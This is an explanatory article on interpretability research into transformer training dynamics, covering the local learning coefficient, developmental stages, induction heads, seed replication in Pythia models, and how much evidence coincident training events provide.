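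Curvature did much better in the networks that Cullen and colleagues studied. These networks show grokking, meaning they fit their training data early but begin to answer new examples correctly only much later. Averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC and the Hessian trace tracked each other closely through this transition. Both peaked before the improvement on new examples and then fell, so either would have put a boundary in about the same place. They diverged only after accuracy levelled off, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network was still becoming simpler, while the directions it still used were becoming steeper.

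## What coincided with the stages, and what tested the link

After drawing the stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in each model that would help interpret the stages. At each checkpoint they measured which predictions the model had learned to make, where its heads attended and how its weights were arranged, then compared the resulting curves with the boundaries.

### The language model's stages

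The table lists the findings for the two-layer language model. The changes in loss (in nats) and in the local learning coefficient (LLC) come from the paper's first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which covers a single run of this model.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
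| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing found |

The loss falls by an average of about 0.43 nats per doubling of training time in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4. These rates are too similar to reveal the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500, but the LLC changes direction at both.

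In LM1 the model learns bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, then calculated the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions. If "ll" follows "te" 60% of the time and "n" follows it 40%, a model that predicts exactly these shares scores 0.67 nats, the lowest possible value, and one that predicts 90% and 10% scores 0.98. The language model came closest to the bigram frequencies around step 900, when it scored 0.3 nats above the minimum. Its score then got worse, as expected once a model uses more of the text than the current token.

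The vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many words are split into pieces, and some of what the model learns in LM1 is how to finish words. Hoogland and colleagues expect the strength of this stage to depend on vocabulary size.

In LM2 the model started to use its positional embedding, the learned vectors that encode each token's place in the text. The researchers set these vectors to zero at saved checkpoints and measured the loss at 13 positions, from the 1st token to the 1,000th. Before step 900 this made almost no difference at any position, but from then on the model did worse without the vectors. During the same stage, it became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux", compared with ordinary text at the same position.

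Near the start of LM2, the two heads that later become induction heads also begin to compose with first-layer heads, thousands of steps before their attention shows any induction pattern. The K-composition score measures this from the heads' weights, as how strongly the keys of a second-layer head depend on what a first-layer head writes. In later stages, the two second-layer heads continue to compose with the two previous-token heads, while their scores with other first-layer heads fall.

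Olsson and colleagues proposed that the changes share a cause, which is that a model learns to compose its layers at the phase change. Here, composition began around step 900, but in-context learning improved only in stage LM4, after step 8,500. If learning to compose caused the improvement, it did so after a long delay. However, the composition score only describes how the weights line up, so composition that affects the model's predictions may have started later.

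The previous-token heads become clearly visible in LM3, but their scores keep rising through LM4, so the boundary at step 8,500 falls in the middle of their development. The induction heads' prefix-matching scores rise during LM4, and the in-context learning score improves in the same stage. This repeats the coincidence found in the 2022 study, in a separately trained model. But LM4 lasts 8,500 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues don't date the two onsets separately, so it remains unknown which came first.

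The first version of the paper defines the prefix-matching score in the usual way, but an appendix to the journal version defines it as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which would pick out duplicate-token heads instead. This may be a mistake in the description, but anyone repeating the work should check the code. In the first version's charts, both heads score below 0.1, compared with about 0.01 for a head that spreads its attention evenly.

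### The regression model's stages

The regression model receives up to eight examples of a hidden linear rule, each with an input of four numbers. The changes in loss and LLC again come from the first version of the paper.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The best guess that ignores the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning; later, embeddings begin to collapse and some attention patterns become fixed |
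| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse predictions for unusually large inputs; many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing found |

The hidden rules average to zero, so the best guess without context is zero. The model's predictions came closest to zero slightly after step 1,000, which matches the first boundary well.

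In-context learning matches its stage less precisely, because it emerges in the first half of LR2 rather than at either end. The model begins to learn from the first four examples and temporarily gets worse at using later ones. At about step 23,000, the benefit of the later examples levels off, while the benefit of the early ones keeps growing until the end of training. None of these changes produces a stage boundary.

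Hoogland and colleagues also tested inputs much larger than those in training. The model's behaviour on them changed course at about steps 1,000, 4,000, 23,000, 80,000 and 130,000. Only the first and last of these changes are close to stage boundaries. The researchers suggest that the other three may reveal further substages within LR2 and LR3. They don't claim to have found every development, and they expect only large changes to appear as separate stages.

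### How much a match found afterwards is worth

Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries first, but they could still choose what to measure. In the first version of their paper, they call these measures post hoc, because choosing the right one requires knowing that a stage exists and something about its content.

An unrelated change can easily begin during a long stage by chance. On a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000, LM2 takes up 32% of the language model's training and LM3 only 4%. An unrelated change that is equally likely to begin anywhere on this scale would begin in LM2 about one time in three. If researchers tried 20 unrelated measures, there would be a 59% chance that at least one began to change in LM3, and a 91% chance that at least one did in LM4.

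This calculation is too harsh on the study because Hoogland and colleagues did not pick measures at random. Earlier work on transformers of different depths had already suggested a progression from bigrams to induction, and LM1 to LM4 broadly follow it. They also did not match any change to LM5 or LR5, although LM5 covers two thirds of the language model's training steps.

A sharp change close to a boundary is much better evidence of a link than a gradual change somewhere inside a stage. The clearest case is the positional embedding, which became useful at step 900. For a stricter test, the researchers could choose the measures and the rule for dating onsets before training a new model, then check whether the onsets lie closer to the stage boundaries than to randomly placed boundaries.

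The first version contained one check that didn't require choosing a particular ability or mechanism. Like Olsson and colleagues, the researchers used principal component analysis to plot training as a path, here from the model's outputs. They looked for points where the path turned in several projections at once, and in the language model they found two, at about steps 7,000 and 17,700. These are within 8% of the stage boundaries at steps 6,500 and 17,000. The other two boundaries had no matching turn.

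The regression model's path turned at about steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. The first turn came at two and a half times the step count of the boundary at step 1,000, the next two were within 20% of boundaries, and the last was inside LR4, where the researchers suspected another substage. The two measurements are quite different, and they partly agree. Random drift can also produce curved paths under this kind of analysis, so the researchers required a turn to appear in several projections. The journal version omits the analysis, and a separate paper develops it.

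### Why the LLC sometimes falls

A rising LLC fits the idea that a model is building new structure, but a falling LLC is harder to interpret. In LM3 the LLC drops by 1.6, which is small compared with the 59 points it gains in the other four stages, though the stage appears in all five seeds. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the drop may be related to how the heads interact, but they leave the question open.

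For the regression model, they propose a more specific explanation. A normalisation layer rescales a vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If such a weight goes to zero, the coordinate no longer carries information forward, and weights that only processed that information stop mattering. Each of these can lower the LLC by up to 1/2, so if 64 weights depended on one lost coordinate, the LLC could fall by as much as 32. The proposed mechanism could therefore produce falls as large as the 12.3 and 44.1 observed. Training used no weight decay, which would have pushed the weights towards zero, so the collapse must have another cause.

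But the argument assumes that the weights become exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know how close to zero is close enough, or whether the collapse accounts for the whole fall in the estimated LLC. The estimate also depends on curvature, so a partial collapse could lower it without changing the true LLC.

### A one-layer model and a toy model

The positional embedding test is an ablation, so it supports claim (c) for one pair of events, but it doesn't test whether degeneracy was related to them.

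In a one-layer language model, the bigram score also reached its minimum at step 900, the positional embedding became useful at the same checkpoint, and predictions of common sequences began to improve. Therefore, none of these developments needs a second layer, and all of them coincide with a stage boundary in both models.

The LLC curves differ, however. In the one-layer model, the LLC appears to fall between step 400 and the second boundary at step 900, while in the two-layer model it rises over LM1, although both models are getting better at bigrams in that period. The direction of the LLC is therefore a poor guide to what a model is learning.

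Hoogland and colleagues also noticed that the fall in the one-layer model comes just before a visible bump in the loss, as the fall in LM3 does in the two-layer model. A one-layer model can't form the usual induction circuit, so the pattern can occur without that circuit. The two falls may have different causes, and the researchers did not look closely at the one-layer case.

The best evidence that the LLC tracks real transitions comes from Zhongtian Chen and colleagues' experiment with the much simpler autoencoders, whose LLC changed suddenly each time they switched encodings. Theorists can list critical points of the autoencoders' loss, where the gradient is zero, so they can define the phases mathematically instead of inferring them from flat stretches of a measured curve.

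*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) explains that Chen and colleagues could not find every Bayesian transition in ordinary training. This makes sense because training moves through the loss landscape in small steps and may never reach a region that a Bayesian analysis favours. Chen and colleagues proposed, however, that every transition in ordinary training has a Bayesian counterpart.

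A language model is a harder case, because its gradient never comes close to zero during realistic training. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that at a stage boundary, part of the model is at a critical point for part of the data. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion constructed weights with which a simplified two-layer transformer predicts from short sequences of tokens, and showed that the gradient at those weights approaches zero as the texts and the weights grow without limit. A model might therefore stay near such a solution for a while before it learns to use longer sequences. But their transformer learns to work out the frequencies from the text in its context, while the language model in stage LM1 had stored bigram frequencies from its training data, so the theory doesn't directly explain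 that stage.

### Measuring single heads

The LLC of a whole model doesn't show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduces two refined versions of the measure to address this. One varies only the weights of a single part of the model, such as an attention head. The other measures the loss on a different kind of data. Researchers can then plot a separate curve for each head, or for each head on each kind of text.

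These separate coefficients don't add up to the LLC of the whole model. For example, the loss (w₁ + w₂)² constrains only the sum of the two weights, so the LLC is 1/2. If w₂ is fixed, the loss is quadratic in w₁, so the coefficient for w₁ alone is also 1/2, and the same holds for w₂ if w₁ is fixed. The two refined coefficients sum to 1, twice the LLC of the whole. A fall in one head's curve in LM3 would suggest where to look for an explanation, but could not show how much of the total fall came from that head.

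In an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), Hoogland describes how his group used the refined LLC to find a new circuit in language models, which they call the multigram circuit. This is more impressive than matching a curve to induction heads, which the researchers already knew about. It shows that the measure can help researchers find an unknown mechanism, but not that a change in degeneracy caused the mechanism to form. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that estimates for single heads also depend on the sampler.

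### Whether many gradual changes would look the same

Some readers of the first version objected that the stages are only roughly discrete, and that a simpler account explains them. In their account, each of a model's many components improves along an S-shaped curve, and some become useful only once others have developed. For example, the language model can learn little beyond bigrams until it has information about position. It can then learn longer sequences and attend to the previous token, which makes induction possible. The product of three numbers that Singh and colleagues used to explain plateaus shows how such a dependence can produce an abrupt change without a transition of the whole model.

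On this account, a flat stretch in the LLC is a gap between groups of changes, and such gaps should become rare in models with more components. Suppose each component takes half a doubling of training time to form, starting at a random point in a run of nine doublings. With five components, the chance that none is forming at a given moment is about 75%. With 100 components, it is 0.3%. A large model could therefore have no visible stages even if every component formed abruptly.

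Defenders of the method accept that changes can overlap, and they offer the refined LLC partly as an answer. They also point to the falls in the LLC, saying that in 2023, before the study, they used the free-energy formula to predict stages in which the LLC falls while the loss stays nearly constant. LR3 and LR4 fit the prediction well, since the loss fell by only 0.07 and 0.05. LM3 fits less well, because the loss kept falling at about the same rate as in the neighbouring stages.

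The critics also argue that anyone who wants to know when an ability appears can simply test for it at each checkpoint. That works for known abilities, but it would not have given a researcher a reason in advance to track the weights of the normalisation layers, one of thousands of things that could be measured.

The many-components account explains the order of LM1 to LM4 at least as well as singular learning theory does, and with fewer assumptions. The regression model supports the LLC more strongly, because its LLC sometimes falls, and an account in which components only add structure gives no reason to expect that. Neither account fully explains these falls yet, and both allow a model to change quickly at some times and slowly at others.

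### From "discrete stages" to "suggestive evidence"

The paper's claims changed across versions. In February 2024, Hoogland and colleagues wrote that in-context learning emerges "in discrete developmental stages", and presented their measurements as validation that the stages were "genuine". A workshop paper from the same year, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* (Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues), still described discrete stages and said that internal structure develops "in tandem with" the geometry of the loss.

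The title of the February 2025 version made a stronger claim, that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. The journal version later that year was retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Its abstract refers to "distinct periods of change" instead of discrete stages and calls the coincidence "suggestive evidence" of a link. In the discussion, Hoogland and colleagues write that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour. A note on this version says that the analysis of the training path has moved to another paper, but gives no reason for the new title.

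The later wording fits the evidence better, because "drives" implies a causal direction that none of the experiments could establish. The LLC depends on the model's weights and its data, so a change in the model's structure can change the LLC directly. The two curves would bend together whether degeneracy steered training towards certain structures or the structures formed for other reasons and changed the degeneracy as a by-product.

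Hoogland and colleagues leave a causal connection to future work, and say that establishing one would also require a better theory of how Bayesian learning relates to gradient-based training. An experiment to test for this connection would have to change how degenerate one solution is, without making it harder to learn in other ways, and see whether training then favours a different solution. Wang and Murfet tried something close to this with their bracket sequences, but the LLC fell where they had meant to raise it.

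## Repeating the run with other seeds, data orders and models

Two training events may coincide in one run by accident. Training again with a different seed, dataset, schedule, model size or architecture can test this. Each repetition tests only the explanations that involve what changed, so anything that stays the same in every run could still make the events coincide.

### What each kind of repetition can rule out

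The table assumes that the coincidence survives the change.

| What changes | What this counts against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | A lucky starting point | An effect of the data or the schedule |
| Data order | A particular stretch of text that triggered both events | An effect of the data as a whole, or of the schedule |
| Dataset | A peculiarity of one collection of text | Patterns common to both collections, such as repeated names |
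| Schedule | A scheduled change as the trigger, if neither event moves with it | Steady pressure from the training data |
| Size | An effect limited to one size | Anything that the sizes share, such as data order |
| Architecture | Dependence on one design | Anything that the designs share |

Researchers often change the initial weights and the data order together, because one seed can control both. This is fine if every run agrees, but if the runs disagree, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem in their labelling task by varying the two separately.

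### Many models once, or one model many times

Olsson and colleagues trained 34 different models once each. Training one model 34 times would have answered a different question.

Suppose 30 different models, each trained once, all show a coincidence. If the runs are independent, the average success rate is probably above 90%, since 0.9^30 is only about 4%. But one of the models might show the coincidence in only half of its runs, and a single run of that model would still have an even chance of showing it. If all 30 runs were of one model instead, the same lower bound would apply to that model's own rate, but the runs would provide no information about other models.

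Single runs also make it hard to interpret differences between models. Suppose induction heads form after 1.4 billion tokens in a two-layer model and after 1.7 billion in a six-layer one. Either the extra layers or the seeds could have caused the delay. If further runs of each model stay within 0.05 billion tokens of the first, depth is the better explanation. If they scatter by 0.3 billion, the seeds alone could account for the original difference.

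The 34 models show that the phase change occurs in transformers of more than one size. They are weaker evidence about its timing, because the models share a data order and, in the small ones, the phase change overlaps with warm-up. Olsson and colleagues trained some small models on a second dataset, which addresses the shared data order but not the overlap with warm-up.

### How often researchers repeated the main results

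| Result | Runs | Measured in the repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Phase change (Olsson and colleagues) | 34 models once each, some small ones also on a second dataset | Loss, in-context learning and attention heads |
| Smeared keys (Olsson and colleagues) | One per model | No repeats |
| Onset of induction heads (Aoyama and colleagues) | Six configurations with three seeds each | Prefix-matching scores |
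| Token reweighting (Wang and Murfet) | Four seeds per condition | Prefix-matching scores |
| Training without copying (Şahin and colleagues) | One main seed per condition, two supplementary runs | Similar trends |
| Syntactic attention in BERT (Chen and colleagues) | Three seeds | Loss, attention structure and grammar |
| Stages from the LLC (Hoogland and colleagues) | One language-model seed in 2024, five in the journal version | Loss and LLC |

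In the last case, the number of seeds makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model with five seeds, each with its own initial weights and batch order. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs, but in three of them the final stage, LM5, split in two. The regression model went through all five of its stages with every seed, and its curves varied very little.

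The comparison across seeds covers only the loss and the local learning coefficient, not the bigram score, the positional embedding test, the prefix-matching scores or the in-context learning score. Hoogland and colleagues say their interpretations of the stages are specific to the main runs, and claim only that similar divisions arise with other seeds.

The co-timing claim is that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in structure and behaviour. The additional runs repeated only the degeneracy measurements, and they show that the changes in degeneracy are regular. Induction heads might form during LM4 in every run, which is plausible because their timing barely varies between seeds in other models. The published comparison doesn't establish this, but the measurements would be easy to add. The BERT study used only three seeds, but it measured both structure and behaviour in all three,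 so it is a more complete replication.

### What five out of five can show

Five successes in five runs may sound close to certainty. Suppose each run independently has a probability *p* of showing the four stages. The probability that all five do is *p*^5. To find the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we can set this equal to 5%:

p^5 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

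If all five runs show the stages, the one-sided 95% lower bound on how often they appear is 55%. If the stages appeared in only 55% of all possible runs, about one in twenty sets of five runs would still show them in all five. The true rate may be much higher, but five runs are too few to show it. The bound is 37% for three successes out of three and 74% for ten out of ten, and it first passes 90% at 29 out of 29.

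The evidence about the split in LM5 is weaker still. With a two-sided interval, three out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. The split may also not reflect a difference in training, because the LLC estimates are noisy at that point and the number of boundaries depends on the chosen tolerance.

The calculation applies to new seeds for the same model, dataset and schedule. It doesn't estimate the probability that the stages would appear in a larger model. A high success rate also wouldn't explain why two events coincide.

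### Onsets that vary between runs

Variation in timing can matter more than the number of successes. The table shows two invented experiments with five runs each. X is the onset of an attention structure, Y is the onset of an improvement in behaviour, and Z is the onset of a simpler ability that should not depend on X. The researcher saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and warm-up ends at step 2,000 in every run.

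| Run | Experiment 1: X | Experiment 1: Y | Experiment 2: X | Experiment 2: Y | Experiment 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,300 | 2,500 | 900 |
| B | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 2,100 | 3,600 | 3,700 | 900 |
| D | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 900 |
| E | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,800 | 2,900 | 1,000 |

In Experiment 1, the same two events occur at the same steps every time, which shows that the coincidence isn't an accident of one seed. But the end of warm-up could set off X and Y separately, with Y taking slightly longer to become visible. This would happen in every run, so more seeds wouldn't rule it out. To test it, the researcher would have to change the length of the warm-up.

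In experiment 2, X and Y occur at different steps in every run, but Y comes late in the same runs as X. If the two were unrelated, the five onsets of Y could fall in any of 5! = 120 orders, and the probability of matching the order of X would be 1/120, or about 0.8%. The warm-up can't explain why both events come 2,200 steps later in run C than in run B, because it was the same in both.

The varying onsets are therefore stronger evidence of a link, but they still don't prove claim (d), that the formation of X produced the change in Y. Something that differs between seeds might delay both. The researcher also measured Z to check whether run C learns everything slowly. Z begins at step 900 or 1,000 in every run, and at 900 in run C, so general slowness is a poor explanation. A more specific shared cause is still possible, such as an earlier mechanism that both X and Y need. Only an intervention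 that delays X without delaying that mechanism could distinguish this possibility from claim (d).

This comparison requires onsets that vary across runs by much more than the distance between checkpoints. It also requires dating the onsets in each run separately, because averaging the curves would make five sharp rises spread over 2,200 steps look like one gradual rise. The variation shouldn't come from one odd run. If four runs had onsets near step 2,000 and a fifth had everything near 3,600, the correlation would be almost perfect, but it would depend entirely on the fifth run.

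### Fifty runs of Pythia

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provided the material for this kind of comparison on real language models. They added 45 training runs to five existing ones from the Pythia family, which made ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints. The seed changes the initial weights and the batches together. It even changes the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length.

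Most runs developed similarly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions began to improve around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) at every model size. van der Wal and colleagues note that this is close to the start of Olsson and colleagues' phase change. They conclude that core abilities emerge at a consistent stage of training, regardless of model size or seed.

However, they didn't measure induction heads in the individual runs. They compared when behaviour changed in their own models with when induction heads appeared in other studies. They also tested behaviour only at steps 512, 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 in this part of training, so the timing of an improvement "around step 1,000" could differ between seeds by hundreds of steps without anyone noticing.

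Pythia's saved checkpoints are too sparse to show small differences in the onset of induction heads. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted puts this onset at about step 390 for Pythia's batch size and text length, and the nearest checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512. If the heads began to form at step 300 with one seed and step 480 with another, both onsets would fall between those two checkpoints.

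Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights themselves. At every checkpoint, they calculated summary statistics such as the overall size of the weights. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assumes that a run moves between a few hidden states with different typical statistics and assigns each checkpoint to one of them. They used five states for every model size, which was close to optimal on a standard criterion. This choice limits how many phases the method can find, as the tolerance does in the LLC method.

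The table gives the average step of each transition, in thousands, and its spread across seeds. The figures for the largest model leave out two unusual runs.

| Weights | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
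| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The first transition in the 160-million-weight model is a real example of the pattern in experiment 1. It happens at step 2,000 with every seed, so its timing cannot correlate with the onset of another event. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest using their runs to look for links between the transitions and the formation of circuits, but warn that early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to be informative, and that researchers may have to intervene in training instead.

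Another of their measurements shows why a fixed learning-rate schedule is a serious alternative explanation. They trained probes to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal vectors, and measured how much the probes changed from one checkpoint to the next. The change roughly followed the learning rate, peaking at around step 2,000, when warm-up ended, and then declining until the end of training. Among the 50 runs, all models of the same size used the same schedule, so their agreement can't show whether the schedule set the timing of that peak.

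The large spread at 410 million weights offers a better opportunity. Researchers could measure attention heads and behaviour in each of these runs and check whether changes in them follow the transitions. They might not, since a transition in the weight statistics may be unrelated to any particular mechanism. Van der Wal and colleagues left the reasons for the spread to future work.

The two unusual runs, both at this size, had loss spikes and finished with clearly lower accuracy. Their weight statistics departed from the normal sequence long before their accuracy fell. However, predicting final accuracy from the sequence of states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which limits its use as an early warning.

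Researchers who train only a few seeds can easily miss a problem like this. Training only five of these ten seeds would have left a 22% chance of missing both unusual runs, and training only one would have left an 80% chance. If researchers include both runs in a correlation, almost any two measures affected by the instability will appear related.

Models trained with different seeds can have similar average accuracy but give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers between seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. They suspect that the early peak occurs because the models choose the same wrong answers before they have learned much.

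### The same functions in different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast inside the models. The researchers looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights throughout 300 billion tokens of training, and tested behaviour in models with up to 12 billion. A circuit here is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that is enough to perform a task. To test a candidate circuit, they ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced the signals on all connections outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

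They used four simple tasks. In one, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the name task, which Dahiya and Blondin also used, it has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens. In most of them, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to complete the years followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the second task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved on that task or just before.

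Tigges and colleagues are reasonably sure that these heads are responsible for the emergence of the abilities. Their evidence is better than timing alone, because interventions on saved models showed that the heads contributed to the answers. This supports claim (c), that the heads carry out part of the computation, but it doesn't show that the abilities would have failed to develop on time without these heads.

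The agreement between sizes also comes from one run per size, on the same data with a shared training set-up. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their results are limited to Pythia. They also suggest that models may first learn what is useful most often. That would make the agreement less surprising, because all Pythia models see the same data and so would learn the same things at similar times. How often a pattern occurs in the data would then be a shared cause of when heads and abilities appear, and new seeds on the same dataset wouldn't change it. Training on data with a different mixture of patterns could test this explanation.

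The individual heads were much less stable than the abilities, and performance on the tasks didn't fall when heads lost their functions. In the 160-million-weight model, one name-mover head in the fifth layer took on its function after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for predicting the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday, lost this function just as a head in another layer gained it.

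To check whether the method of solving the name task had changed, the researchers measured how much of each step depended on heads with the expected functions. These heads generally accounted for more than 50% of each step, and their share stayed stable after the circuit had formed. Some details differed with model size. The larger models used duplicate-token heads for this task, but the 160-million-weight model didn't.

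The position paper by Biderman and colleagues uses this study to argue that researchers should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same between models. It also cites Rivière and Trott (2025), who studied attention heads that help a model identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word and found that the most important heads sit in different layers depending on the seed. A claim that a particular head in a particular layer forms when the model learns to distinguish senses could therefore be false in a run with another seed, while a claim about heads with that function would still hold.

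A looser description makes the claim easier to replicate, but also easier to satisfy by coincidence. A large model has hundreds of heads, so at least one with a given function may begin to form during almost any long stretch of training. Researchers should therefore choose the test for the function and the required score before looking at new runs.

Biderman and colleagues argue that when researchers confirm an association throughout training and across different settings, "we can be confident in the link". They present induction heads as a success. They also cite a study by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained hundreds of small models and correlated attention patterns with behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The study uses differences between runs as evidence instead of averaging over them, as in experiment 2.

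Repeated runs are good evidence that events belong together if they vary the other things that could make the events coincide. A hundred runs with the same warm-up test only one warm-up, and models of ten sizes trained on the same data test only one dataset. The work on syntactic attention in BERT, one of the paper's own examples, is convincing mainly because the researchers changed when the structure formed. Later studies have also revised our understanding of the link between induction heads and in-context learning. Biderman and colleagues note that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they store it in their weights. We can be confident that the two are linked in some way, but not that every version of the claim is right.

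### One phase becomes three

Changing the task can change the number of events to match. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with two attention layers and an MLP classifier. Each prompt contained four items with their labels, followed by a new item to label. The labels depended on which of several tasks applied, much as the right answer for "Greece" is "Athens" in one task and "Greek" in another. The model usually couldn't get the correct answer by copying, so it had to work out the task from the examples.

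With one task, accuracy rose in a single phase, as in earlier experiments on induction heads, but with two or more tasks it rose in three phases. With three tasks, accuracy levelled off at 30% to 40%, then at about 75%, before reaching 100%.

Each phase had a different attention pattern. At first the model attended only to the new item and guessed between the labels that item had in different tasks. It then also used the labels in the prompt, but without connecting them to their items. In the last phase, it combined each item with its label and could identify the task. The attention scores changed at about the same time as the jumps in accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues plotted results from several seeds.

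The second phase improves accuracy by elimination. Suppose there are two tasks and *K* items, each task gives every item a different label, and no item has the same label in both tasks. The new item then has two possible labels. No item appears twice in the prompt, so if one of the two labels is already there, it belongs to another item and the other label must be correct. The four labels in the prompt come from the *K* − 1 labels that are wrong for the new item, so they include the wrong candidate with probability 4/(*K* − 1). Otherwise the model has to guess, which gives an accuracy of

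½ + 2/(K − 1)

The formula gives an accuracy of 79% for eight items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the second attention pattern matched these predictions closely. With 128 items, the formula gives less than 52%, barely better than guessing. In the experiments with three tasks, the second phase also disappeared from the accuracy curve when there were 128 or 256 items. The number of visible phases therefore depends on both the data and the mechanisms a model can form.

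Minegishi and colleagues then gave each layer two attention heads instead of one. Accuracy now rose smoothly instead of in clear steps. One head developed a pattern like that of the first phase, while the other came to combine items with their labels. The model's attention scores still changed abruptly. For example, a pattern like that of the second phase appeared temporarily around step 30,000.

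Training the one-head model with more seeds would have kept confirming that attention and accuracy jump together. Adding a head removed the jump in accuracy but not the changes in attention, so the two jumps coincided partly because each layer had only one head.
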